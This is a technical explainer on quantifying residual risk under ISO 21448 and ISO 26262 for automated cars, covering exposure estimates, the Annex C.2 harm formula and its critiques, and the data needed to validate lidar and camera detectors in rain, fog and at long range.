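Engineers rarely have to measure these shares themselves. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) has gathered statistical data and published a catalogue that assigns classes to typical situations.

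ISO defined the exposure classes for operational situations, such as driving on a wet road or in heavy traffic, in which a malfunction would be dangerous. They express how often a fault would matter if it happened, and engineers deal with the likelihood of the fault separately. A triggering condition helps to cause the wrong output, so how often it occurs also affects how often the output is wrong. Engineers can use the classes to describe how common a shadowed face is, but the result isn't an exposure rating in the sense of ISO 26262.

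The classes are also broad, and a small difference near a boundary can change the safety requirements. ISO 26262 bases the Automotive Safety Integrity Level on the sum of the class numbers for exposure, severity and controllability. A sum of 10, the highest possible, requires level D, the strictest. A hazardous event with the highest severity and the worst controllability (S3 and C3) requires level B if its exposure is E2 and level C if it is E3. For such an event, an increase in exposure from 0.9% to 1.1% therefore raises the required level, but a further increase to 9% does not.

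### A worked estimate for the turned and shadowed face

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that drivers have their heads turned 5% of the time. Shadow falls on the driver's face 10% of the time overall, but 30% of the time when the head is turned, perhaps because a turned head shades part of the face.

An engineer who knows only the two overall figures might assume that the conditions are independent and multiply them:

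0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5% of driving time

The correct calculation uses the share of shadow among turned heads:

0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5% of driving time

For someone who drives 300 hours a year, the estimate rises from 1.5 hours to 4.5. Using the exposure classes of ISO 26262, the engineer would put the condition in E2 by assuming independence, but it belongs in E3.

Engineers can't detect this error from the two overall figures, because the combined share could be anywhere from 0%, if shadow never falls on a turned face, to 5%, if it always does. Separate surveys of head movements and lighting would therefore not be enough, however large they were. Engineers have to record head angle and lighting in the same car at the same moment.

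The example also shows that Fahmy and colleagues' wording is ambiguous. The likelihood of shadow "while" the head is turned could mean 30%, the share of head-turned time in which there is shadow, or 1.5%, the share of all driving time in which both conditions hold. Occurrence is the second figure, so an engineer who used 30% by mistake would estimate the risk 20 times too high.

Dependence can also distort the next step, when the engineer accounts for exposure. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that a wrong path would lead into other traffic during 20% of driving time. If the driver's pose were independent of the traffic, the condition and the dangerous scenario would coincide for 0.3% of driving time. But if half of the time with a turned and shadowed face fell within those periods, because drivers look around more in traffic, the share would be 0.75%. If drivers instead turned to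 talk to passengers mostly on empty roads, 0.3% would be too high. The engineer can't tell which is the case without recordings that show the driver and the traffic at the same time.

### How the system changes its own exposure

Even a perfect count from today's traffic may be wrong for a new system. Putze and colleagues give the example of having a truck in front of the car. This is more likely if the system works only when following another vehicle, or if its ODD is limited to traffic jams. The probability also changes if the route planner prefers highways. They conclude that manufacturers must validate such probabilities for their own system or justify using values from elsewhere.

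The permitted roads also matter in the driver-monitoring example. If the steering function operates only on highways, figures from all driving would include many head turns at urban junctions, where the function is off. But drivers may look away more often once the car is steering, so recordings of manual driving could understate how often heads turn with the function on. These errors work in opposite directions but may not cancel out.

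Putze and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier risk study by de Gelder and colleagues, which also estimated exposure from experienced drivers on a prescribed route. An automated car might not meet the same scenarios at the same rates. For instance, if it kept a larger gap to the vehicle ahead than those drivers did, other drivers might cut in more often. The study also simulated two triggering conditions, but did not consider how likely each was to occur within the traffic scenarios whose exposure it estimated.

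Manufacturers can correct some of these errors once customers are using the system. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the field monitoring that ISO 21448 requires can include checking whether the residual risk estimate made at release was accurate. This works only for conditions that the cars can record.

### Conditions that no sensor records

Fleet data can't show how often a condition occurs if none of the cars detect it. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023), a talk on measuring the risk of automated driving, considers sheets of ice on the roof of a truck. The slides mark traffic data, proving grounds and simulation as unsuitable for estimating how often this occurs. Traffic recordings would rarely show the top of a truck. On a proving ground or in a simulator, engineers decide how much ice to put there, so they can test how the car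 reacts but can't learn how common the ice is in winter.

Sometimes a related signal can stand in for the missing one. The wiper setting gives a rough idea of rain, though drivers also use the wipers to clean the windscreen and may leave them off in light drizzle. If the network fails only above a certain intensity of rain, engineers would first have to compare wiper settings with measured rainfall. The rules that SEDE learns need a similar conversion, because their limits are simulator settings such as the angle of a lamp, and a production car has no signal that corresponds directly to that angle.

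Engineers who count turned heads from the driver-monitoring camera's own output may undercount the condition they want to measure. If a network in the system misreads faces that are turned and in shadow, the log may show those drivers as looking at the road. People could instead label a random sample of video clips by hand, but this would require footage of customers inside their cars. Reichenbächer and colleagues list the protection of personal data among the limits on what production cars can collect.

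## Ice falling from a truck: from triggering condition to probability of harm

Putze and colleagues trace a triggering condition through to an injury in an example about ice on a truck's roof. An automated car is following the truck, and the car's design has two weaknesses. Its sensors can observe the load of the vehicle ahead only to a limited extent, which is a performance insufficiency. Its specification also describes a poor evasive manoeuvre for when a load falls off, which is an insufficiency of specification.

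### Two paths to the same injury

In one path, the car does not recognise the plates of ice while they are still on the truck's roof, so it does not drop back. Failing to drop back is the hazardous behaviour, and the short distance to the truck is the hazard. The ice can hit the car and injure the people inside only if it slides off while the car is too close.

The other path begins when the ice falls. The car starts the evasive manoeuvre in its specification, but another vehicle is in the next lane. A basic accident avoidance system then stops the manoeuvre to prevent a side collision, and the ice hits the car. The manoeuvre can also cause different injuries if the car hits the vehicle beside it, rolls over, or swerves on an icy road into oncoming traffic.

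Falling ice has a different role in each path. When the car is too close, falling ice makes the short distance dangerous, so its probability counts toward exposure. Its probability counts toward occurrence when the car swerves, because the ice is then the triggering condition. Engineers therefore have to determine a condition's role separately for each calculation.

Some of ISO's examples treat a collision as the hazard. Putze and colleagues instead treat the short distance as the hazard because it comes earlier in the chain of events, so countermeasures such as emergency braking are still possible until impact.

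### The formula in Annex C.2

Annex C.2 of ISO 21448 gives an example of how to turn an accepted rate of harm into a rate of hazardous behaviour that engineers can test:

A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

The vertical bar means "given". The terms are:

- A_H is the accepted rate of harm, for example per hour of driving.
- R_HB is the rate of hazardous behaviour.
- P(E|HB) is the probability that the circumstances allow harm when the hazardous behaviour occurs.
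- P(C|E) is the probability that nobody can control the situation in those circumstances.
- P(S|C) is the probability that the uncontrolled situation leads to harm of the severity in question.

Without the last three factors, engineers would have to treat every hazardous behaviour as if it hurt someone. Betschinske and colleagues describe this approach in the standard's example of an automatic emergency braking system, which must not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This limit is cautious, because many unnecessary braking manoeuvres don't lead to a collision, but it makes the test much longer.

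The figures in the following calculation are invented. Suppose the accepted rate is 10⁻⁸ harms per hour, or one in 100 million hours, and each of the three factors is 0.1. The tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour is then:

R_HB = 10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵ per hour

To find out how long the car must drive to demonstrate this, the annex assumes that hazardous behaviours follow a Poisson distribution, which means that they occur independently and at a constant average rate. The probability of seeing none in τ hours is then e^(−R_HB × τ). For 95% confidence, a car at the tolerable rate must have no more than a 5% chance of getting through the test without a hazardous behaviour. This gives the validation time:

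τ = −ln(1 − confidence) / R_HB = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁵ ≈ 300,000 hours

A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would need 300 days. Without the three factors, the same calculation gives 300 million hours, which would take those cars more than 800 years.

The test is also hard to pass. If the car's true rate is half the tolerable one, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 hours without a hazardous behaviour. At a tenth of the tolerable rate, the chance is 74%. Betschinske and colleagues explain that engineers can't simply extend a failed test, because this would raise the chance of passing an unsafe car. Engineers could decide in advance to allow one hazardous behaviour, but the test would then take about 474,000 hours.

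A constant rate is a poor assumption for ice on trucks. A fleet could drive 300,000 hours in summer without encountering any, and those hours would provide no evidence of how the car behaves in January. Betschinske and colleagues stress that the calculation is justified only if the test covers the relevant scenarios, for example through the choice of routes.

### Choosing the accepted rate

The calculation starts from an accepted rate of harm, which the manufacturer has to justify. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses rates that Berk calculated from accident data, about 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the United States and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for German highways. Demonstrating the German rate directly would take about 20 million hours. Both rates are limits for the whole system, so injuries from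 falling ice could account for only a small part of either.

Accident statistics need adjusting before they can serve as a limit. Betschinske and colleagues report that, in the emergency braking example, the standard suggests a safety factor that makes the limit stricter than human performance. A second factor corrects for rear-end collisions that follow justified braking, since these shouldn't be compared with unnecessary braking.

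Even a rate as low as 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour would mean about three injuries a year in a fleet of a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year. Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk*, a preview of a 2025 conference talk, announces a stricter reference, "effectively no fleet incidents". Under such a reference, the accepted rate per hour would have to fall as the manufacturer sells more cars.

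### What is wrong with the formula

Putze and colleagues object that the conditional probabilities are incomplete. P(C|E) depends on the circumstances but not on what the car did, and P(S|C) depends only on the loss of control. A correct chain would condition each factor on all the earlier steps, so the last factor would be P(S|C,E,HB).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that drivers fail to cope with ice falling ahead of them in 10% of cases, and that most of them were keeping a normal distance. A car that follows too closely leaves less time to react, so the failure rate for that car might be 50%. If engineers still use 10%, they will accept 10⁻⁵ hazardous behaviours per hour, and the car will cause five times as many injuries as the criterion allows.

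The formula also does not add up different causes of the same harm. If engineers apply it separately to the short distance and the evasive manoeuvre, with the same invented factors, it allows each behaviour to occur 10⁻⁵ times per hour. Together they would then cause 2 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour, twice the accepted rate, so the two behaviours have to share that rate. If each gets half, the test time required without a hazardous behaviour doubles to about 600,000 hours, although the same test drives can count towards both.

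Finally, the annex treats the three factors as known from field data, but controllability depends on the system, as does the chance of having a truck ahead. Field data mostly come from people who were driving themselves, while the person in an automated car may be reading. Errors in the factors also multiply. If all three are really 0.2 instead of 0.1, a car that just meets the target causes eight times the accepted rate of harm. Since each factor needs its own evidence, Putze and colleagues conclude that a single validation target is not enough.

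Putze and colleagues argue that these problems go beyond the simplifications one would expect in an example, even one that uses artificial values in an annex that is only guidance. I think the missing sum is the most serious problem, because the annex does not mention the omission even as a simplifying assumption, and an engineer who copies the formula for each behaviour will accept too much risk without noticing.

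### An upper bound over all known paths

Putze and colleagues propose a replacement that includes the triggering condition and adds up the paths:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

H is the harm, T is a triggering condition, B is a hazardous behaviour and E is a hazardous event. The sum runs over every known combination of T, B and E that can lead to the harm. If the acceptance criterion applies to a particular severity S, each product is also multiplied by P(S|H,E,B,T). The table applies the bound to the two ice paths, using invented figures.

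| Term | Car too close | Poor evasive manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| P(T), per hour of driving | Ice lies on the truck ahead: 0.001 | Ice falls from the truck ahead: 0.000001 |
| Probability of B, given T | The car does not drop back: 0.4 | The car starts the poor manoeuvre: 0.1 |
| Probability of E, given B and T | The ice falls while the car is too close: 0.001 | A vehicle is in the next lane: 0.3 |
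| Probability of H, given E, B and T | The ice injures someone: 0.02 | The manoeuvre stops and the ice injures someone: 0.1 |
| Product, per hour | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

Each path is below the accepted rate of 10⁻⁸, but their sum, 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, is above it. Engineers can also use the table to choose a remedy. If better sensors halved the probability that the car fails to drop back, the sum would fall to 7 × 10⁻⁹.

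The sum is an upper bound because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the Bonferroni inequality). A car might follow too closely and then also make the poor manoeuvre, and the sum would then count one injury twice. The true probability for these two paths therefore lies between 8 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. If the sum is above the limit, this calculation can't show that the car is safe enough, though it may be.

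Engineers can get a more exact result by subtracting the overlaps, but they then need the probability of every combination of paths. Ten paths would require up to 1,023 terms instead of ten. A shorter version of the chain, from Putze's talk, leaves out the hazardous event and goes directly from the behaviour to the harm. It has fewer factors, but one of them combines the chance that ice falls with the chance that it hurts someone, and these require different kinds of data.

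In the talk, Putze also rates three sources of data for each factor in the path where the car is too close. The table shows the ratings, using "qualified" for those Putze puts in brackets.

| Factor | Traffic data | Proving ground | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | No | No | No |
| Hazardous behaviour | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hazardous event | Yes | Qualified no | Qualified no |
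| Harm | Qualified yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severity | Qualified yes | Yes | Yes |

Estimating the probability of harm takes more than one source of data. Recordings of other cars can't show whether the new car will drop back from a truck with ice on it, but engineers can test this on a proving ground. They can use traffic data to estimate how often ice falls from trucks, since this hardly depends on the car behind.

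### Paths that nobody has identified

The bound holds only if engineers have identified every combination that can lead to the harm. An unidentified combination adds to the real risk but not to the sum, so the sum can be too low even when every factor in it is correct.

The ice example is incomplete in this respect. Putze and colleagues mention that a car can also get too close by not making enough room for a vehicle approaching from the side. If that vehicle is a truck with ice on its roof, the same injury can follow, but their diagram omits this behaviour. Ice can also hit a car that has kept a proper distance and done nothing wrong. The sum has no term for such injuries, so engineers who compare it with accident statistics should exclude them from the statistics too.

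General test driving gives only a weak upper bound on the unknown part. If a fleet drives 300,000 hours without any hazardous behaviour that engineers can't trace to a listed condition, they can be 95% confident that such behaviours occur less than once in 100,000 hours. But they can't multiply this rate by 0.1 three times, because they don't know the exposure or controllability of an unknown situation. Without those factors, the upper bound for unknown paths is a thousand times the accepted rate of harm in the example.

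This is one reason road testing is still necessary even when the risk is broken down. Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce test driving, including breaking down the risk, and concluded that none can fully replace it.

### Definitions that run in a circle

Engineers can assign a probability to a hazardous behaviour only if they can tell whether one has occurred. But ISO never defines "hazardous behaviour", although it uses the term to define hazards, triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies.

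The standard's diagrams place hazardous behaviour between its causes (the insufficiency and the triggering condition) and its result (the hazard), but using this as the definition would be circular. Putze and colleagues point out that the problem also affects the central term, SOTIF, which depends on both hazards and functional insufficiencies.

To repair the definitions, they start from harm, which does not depend on any of the other terms. They take their definition of a hazard, a potential source of harm whatever its cause, from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards. They can then define hazardous behaviour by the hazards it can lead to, and leave the definitions of triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies unchanged.

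Putze and colleagues also remove the failure mode from the definition of exposure. They define exposure as being in a scenario in which the hazard can lead to harm if the hazardous behaviour occurs during that scenario. They add the system itself to those who can control a situation, because an automated car may have to brake for the ice without a person's help.

By definition, an acceptance criterion concerns risk and therefore harm, but Putze and colleagues found that the standard also applies the term to hazardous behaviours, hazards and hazardous events. In the invented example, the limit is 10⁻⁸ per hour for harm and 10⁻⁵ per hour for hazardous behaviour, so a supplier who mistakes one limit for the other will be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

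The repaired definition still doesn't specify where hazardous behaviour begins. Following a truck at almost any distance can lead to a hazard if the ice flies far enough, so engineers have to set a limit, such as a minimum gap in seconds. ISO allows for this in a note, under which acceptance criteria can take the form of physical parameters that define hazardous behaviour. Czarnecki and Kuwajima specify hazardous behaviours as patterns and evaluate their severity with models of how the car and its surroundings behave.

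Putze and colleagues acknowledge that terms can be consistent without being useful. The standard equates the intended function with the specified function, although what society demands, what engineers intend and what they write down can all differ. In the evasive manoeuvre, for example, the car does what its specification requires.

The repair has not changed the standard, whose 2022 edition is still current. When Betschinske and colleagues discussed the Annex C.2 formula in 2025, they repeated the objections to it and mentioned no reply from the standard's authors. Work on the terms has continued at the German Aerospace Center, where Putze and colleagues wrote their paper. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (Ahlbrecht et al., 2025) maps the standard's terms to those of STPA, the hazard analysis used in the highway chauffeur study. In one of its examples, snow covers a kerb, the car does not perceive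 the lane well enough, and it drives over the kerb.

### Later ways of dividing the risk

Betschinske and colleagues consider the Annex C.2 approach ready to use, provided that engineers check and document the dependencies between the factors. However, they criticise the formula because it leaves out how certain each factor is. In the worked example, the 95% confidence applies only to the rate of hazardous behaviour. If the three factors of 0.1 are rough estimates, nobody can claim 95% confidence that the car meets the limit for harm.

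They also describe a way to shorten the test by counting a more frequent event that precedes the hazardous behaviour. An emergency braking system may wrongly predict a collision many times for each time it brakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that at most one false prediction in 100 leads to braking and that the tolerable rate of false braking is 10⁻⁵ per hour. The tolerable rate of false predictions is then 10⁻³ per hour, which engineers can check in about 3,000 hours instead of 300,000. But they first need enough data to support the figure of one in 100.

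Engineers can also divide the risk between redundant sensors. If either of two sensors is enough to keep the car safe, each can have a less demanding target, provided they don't fail for the same reason. A camera and a lidar mounted below the height of the truck's roof would both miss the ice, so engineers could not multiply their failure probabilities as if the failures were independent.

Yu and colleagues criticise Putze and colleagues for not explaining how to obtain the probabilities in their bound. Their own formula sums over the performance limitations of the car's perception, planning and actuators:

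λ = Σ p(PL) × p(E|PL) × p(C|E) × p(S|C)

Here λ is the risk of the whole system and PL is a performance limitation. They then reduce the sum to two limitations of perception, missing a real object and detecting one that isn't there. To estimate p(E|PL), they insert these errors into simulated traffic scenarios and calculate the share that end in a collision. The scenarios come from aerial recordings of congested Chinese highways.

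This gives developers a concrete target for a detector, but the formula again omits the earlier steps from its last two factors and does not separate the triggering conditions. A detector could therefore meet its average target and still fail nearly every time there is ice on a truck. Yu and colleagues also treat planning errors as negligible, because engineers can check planning software thoroughly against its requirements in simulation. The evasive manoeuvre would pass such a check, since the requirement itself is wrong.

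*When and How Severely* (2026) sets separate limits without multiplying them. It tests neural networks that plan a car's path by adding noise to their sensor input. A scenario passes if the noise stays below that scenario's limit and the share of errors in the two most severe of six classes stays within a budget. A single noise limit was too strict for four of the six scenarios. Setting a noise limit for each scenario can therefore preserve useful driving conditions, but the limits don't give a probability of harm, because the study doesn't address what level of risk is acceptable for release.

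Manufacturers have also begun to use quantitative methods for approval. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the framework behind the release and regulatory approval of BMW's first Level 3 system. The framework includes estimating the residual risk by stochastic simulation, which draws many random combinations of conditions and calculates what happens in each. The simulation can represent dependencies that multiplying separate factors would miss, such as trucks carrying ice mainly on days when the road is also slippery. However, its users still have to specify how often trucks carry ice.

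## A lidar car detector at long range and in rain: how much data a condition needs

Once engineers know how often a car meets a condition such as rain, they still have to measure how often its network fails there. The network's average accuracy on a test set can't tell them this, because the average mixes all conditions in the proportions of the test set:

overall error rate = Σ share of condition c × error rate in condition c

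Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector is wrong 2% of the time in dry weather and 10% of the time in rain. If 5% of the test data come from rain, the overall error rate in the test is 2.4%. For customers who drive in rain 30% of the time, the same detector has an error rate of 4.4%.

A separate limit for each condition avoids this problem. If the error rate is below 1% in both dry weather and rain, it is below 1% in any mixture of the two, as long as the rain in the tests resembles the rain on the road. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether a lidar car detector that meets such a limit in one condition also meets it in another. They also calculated how many recordings this test requires.

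### A threshold chosen in one condition and used in another

Patel and Jung used two public collections of driving recordings. KITTI contains clear-weather daytime driving around Karlsruhe in Germany, while nuScenes also includes rain. For each collection, they trained four PointPillars networks, which find objects in lidar point clouds. Each network started from different random values, so their detections sometimes differ. The combined detector reports a car when at least three networks place a box in roughly the same position. A detection counts as correct if its box and a box that human annotators drew around a car overlap by at least half of the total space the two boxes cover.

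The disagreement between the networks provides two measures of uncertainty. Spatial uncertainty is 1 minus the average overlap between the networks' boxes. Existence uncertainty is 1 minus their average confidence, where a network that finds no car counts as having zero confidence. If three networks find a car with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the fourth finds none, the existence uncertainty is 1 − 2.4/4 = 0.4.

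The detector rejects every detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold, so the software that plans the vehicle's path never receives it. A low threshold removes false detections, which might make the vehicle brake without reason, but it also removes correct ones. Patel and Jung set a limit on the share of accepted detections that are wrong. They calculated this share for each frame (one point cloud) and averaged it over all frames. A frame with ten accepted detections, one of them wrong, counts as 0.1, and a frame with no accepted detections counts as 0.

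To choose a threshold, they ran a statistical test on each candidate, starting with the lowest, and kept the last one before the first failure. If the data are independent, the chosen threshold meets the limit with at least 95% probability, but only in the condition that supplied the data. They then applied the same threshold in another condition and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there.

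| Outcome | Confidence interval | What engineers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Entirely within the limit | Use the threshold there, if enough real cars still get through |
| Not applicable | Entirely above the limit | Choose another threshold, restrict the function or add a safeguard elsewhere in the car |
| Not determined | Includes values on both sides of the limit | Record more data and treat the condition as unverified |

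Patel and Jung moved thresholds from near cars to far ones, from clear weather to rain and from one dataset to the other, and also made each of these moves in reverse. "Far" meant beyond the median distance of the detections, about 35 metres on KITTI and 21 metres on nuScenes. They treated far distance and rain as potential triggering conditions because both affect the point cloud. A distant car returns fewer laser points, and droplets and wet roads change what the sensor receives. Moving between datasets also changes the networks, so they used those moves only for comparison.

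### Thousands of frames from a few dozen recordings

A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds and is annotated every half second, so about 40 frames show the same road in the same weather, with many of the same cars. If the detector mistakes a bush for a car in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next. The validation set has 6,019 frames but only 150 scenes, and its 968 daytime rain frames come from 24 scenes.

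Patel and Jung analysed the data twice, once counting every frame as independent and once counting each whole recording as one unit. Each analysis gave 240 outcomes, including repeats with five random divisions of the data. In the frame-based analysis, 168 outcomes were either applicable or not applicable, compared with only 5 in the recording-based analysis. All five were applicable and concerned nuScenes with a lenient limit of 10%. Because the frames depend on one another, a safety argument can use only the recording-based analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 also lists nearly identical frames in training and test data as a lack of independence.

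The results by frame can still indicate where problems may lie. With a limit of 10%, thresholds usually failed for at least one of the two uncertainty measures after a move into far distance or rain. With a limit of 1%, only the move from nuScenes to KITTI using spatial uncertainty failed in all five divisions of the data. No move between clear weather and rain failed at 1%.

However, the thresholds that still met the 1% limit when moved to another condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. The strict limit seems to be the main reason, because even thresholds chosen in the condition itself typically kept no more than a third. Some thresholds met the limit by accepting almost no detections. A frame with no detections counts as 0, so a detector that never reports a car would meet every limit of this kind.

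Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second limit, on missed cars. On nuScenes, the detector found only about 40% of the marked cars even before it rejected any detections. This was partly because the researchers had trained those networks for about half the usual time. A commercial detector would probably keep more cars, but its developers would also have to deal with dependent frames.

### Why the usual measure misses the change in rain

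Researchers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The table shows how the AUROC changed in four of the moves, along with the share of wrong detections before any rejection.

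| Move | Uncertainty measure | AUROC | Share of wrong detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

At long range, the AUROC fell, so an engineer monitoring it would have noticed a problem. In rain, the AUROC rose slightly, but the mean share of wrong detections among those accepted also rose, from 9% to 17%, with a threshold chosen in clear weather to limit that share to 10%.

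This can happen because the AUROC compares wrong detections with correct ones but doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Suppose a threshold always accepts 80% of the correct detections and 20% of the wrong ones. If 33 of 100 detections are wrong, it accepts about 54 correct and 7 wrong ones, so 11% of the accepted detections are wrong. If 42 of 100 are wrong, 15% of the accepted detections are wrong, even though the threshold separates them equally well.

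The effect in rain was larger because of how the wrong detections were spread over the frames. A wrong detection raises the average more when its frame has few other accepted detections, and a frame whose only accepted detection is wrong counts as 1. When Patel and Jung pooled all accepted detections, the share of wrong ones rose only from 0.12 to 0.17.

Correct and wrong detections were easier to separate on KITTI than on nuScenes, but their spatial uncertainties were lower. The median for correct detections was 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI. A threshold set on nuScenes was therefore too high for KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%.

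It is unclear whether rain caused the higher error rate. Patel and Jung counted a scene as rain if its description contained the word "rain", which doesn't distinguish a downpour from a wet road. The rain scenes also differed from the others in location and traffic. There were only 24 rain scenes, so a few unusual streets could account for much of the increase.

### How many clean recordings a limit requires

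The minimum amount of data follows from a short calculation. Suppose a detector fails in exactly a share α of independent units, where a unit may be a recording or an encounter with a condition. The chance that n units all pass without a failure is (1 − α)ⁿ. Engineers want this chance to be no greater than δ, the risk they accept of approving a detector that misses the limit:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure bound:

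n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a limit of 1% and an accepted risk of 5%, n must be at least 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so engineers need 299 units without a failure. A limit of 0.1% requires about ten times as many, 2,995. Reducing the accepted risk from 5% to 1% at the 1% limit raises the number only from 299 to 459.

These are minimums. If one of the units contains a failure, engineers need 473 units instead of 299. The minimums apply only to showing that a detector meets a limit, and a few recordings full of errors may be enough to show that it doesn't.

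Patel and Jung need 299 error-free recordings to choose a threshold for the 1% limit and another 368 to test it. The test needs more because a 95% interval leaves a risk of only 2.5% at each end. They had 9 to 12 rain scenes for each purpose, and 12 error-free scenes could only have shown that the error rate was below about 26%.

At 20 seconds each, 667 scenes would make less than four hours of footage. But engineers can't collect them all on one rainy afternoon, because scenes from the same drive share the weather, the area and the car. The main difficulty is therefore finding hundreds of separate occasions with rain.

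### Conditions with few observations

Engineers often have to set priorities before they have hundreds of recordings. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a method that divides driving into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keeps a separate estimate for each. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (observations + 2)

The method also gives an uncertainty of 2 / (observations + 2), which is 1 with no observations and falls as observations increase. Herd and colleagues applied the method to YOLOv12, a network that detects objects in camera images, using BDD100K, a public collection of driving images. The table shows how well the network detected people.

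| Situation | People in the images | People found | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear weather, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The network found 65.3% of people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog. Herd and colleagues cite this situation as one that needs more testing before the detector operates there, but there is already good reason to suspect a weakness. If the network's true detection rate in fog were 65%, the chance of finding 5 or fewer of the 22 would be below one in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the 22 cases are independent, and it would be much less convincing if they came from two or three images.

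CUBICS then weights each estimate by how often its situation occurs. The weighted average was also 65.3%, because Herd and colleagues took the frequencies from the same images. The main reason for weighting is to let engineers use frequencies from customers' driving, which would give a different average. The weighted estimate's uncertainty was about 21 times higher than the pooled estimate's, as if there were only about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650. It was higher because it includes the uncertainty about rarely seen situations and about how often each situation occurs, which the pooled estimate ignores.

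The method can also be used when the car's situation is uncertain. If there is an 80% chance that it is raining, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of one in dry weather. Mislabelled data remain a problem, especially in rare situations. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some results from clear days as foggy dawns, the estimate for foggy dawns soon became too optimistic.

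Unlike Patel and Jung's test, CUBICS gives an estimate even from a single observation. The images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the network missed it, so the estimated success rate is (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or a third. This figure depends mostly on the starting assumption of 50%, so engineers can use it to decide where to collect data but not to show that a detector meets a limit.

Finer divisions make such nearly empty situations more common. Ten features with three values each, such as light, medium and heavy rain, would produce 59,049 situations. Herd and colleagues also point out that the method can't account for situations that nobody has defined, and that old observations may no longer apply if the network's performance changes over time.

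A lack of data can itself make a condition look dangerous. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated the risk that a PointPillars detector would miss a stopped car ahead often enough to cause a crash. They treated 14 or more misses in 55 frames as hazardous and separated crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 metres) from all others.

| | Crowded scenes | Other scenes |
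|---|---|---|
| Frames tested with a car ahead | 67 | 1,479 |
| Measured miss rate | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Upper limit on the chance of 14 or more misses | 2.06 × 10⁻³ | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |

Crowded scenes made up only 3.5% of all frames, but after weighting they accounted for 89% of the calculated limit on hazardous misses, even though the detector missed fewer cars in them than in other scenes. Their share is so large because there were only 67 crowded frames, which leaves a wide margin of error that the calculation for 14 misses then magnifies. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, their contribution would fall from about 9 × 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁷. The data therefore don't show a weakness in crowded scenes that would justify retraining the network for them.

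These figures hold only if misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues accept that they are not independent for unusual cars, whose misses tend to cluster. For those cars, the chance of 14 misses could be close to the chance of a single miss, thousands of times higher than the table's figure for ordinary scenes.

### Staged encounters and road hours

The worked example from Annex C.2 allowed a car 10⁻⁵ hazardous behaviours per hour. Suppose that one known condition causes all of them, and that a car meets this condition once in 1,000 hours. The tolerable chance of failure per encounter is then:

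10⁻⁵ / 10⁻³ = 0.01, or 1%

By the zero-failure bound, 299 encounters without a failure are enough to show this with 95% confidence. But a car would have to drive for about 299,000 hours to meet the condition that many times on the road, about the same as the 300,000 hours of ordinary test driving in the original calculation. Knowing the condition saves time only if engineers can produce it on a test track or in a simulator. If staging one encounter takes 15 minutes, 299 of them take about 75 hours.

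*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020), where ISO's method of splitting the rate originated, illustrates the same point with a calculation. A car has to stop for objects lying on the road and may have at most one collision per million kilometres. Engineers can demonstrate this with 90% confidence by showing that objects appear less than once per 1,000 kilometres and that the car fails to brake for fewer than one in 1,000 of them. If both true rates are half these limits, the first part has an 80% chance of success with about 26,500 kilometres of road data, and the second has the same chance with about 15,900 encounters.

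However, a car would have to drive about 32 million kilometres to meet that many objects on the road. Testing the collision rate directly would take about 4 million kilometres with a similar chance of success. Splitting the rate therefore makes the test longer unless the encounters come from a source other than road driving. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest using laboratory experiments to test the detector and public data to estimate the number of objects.

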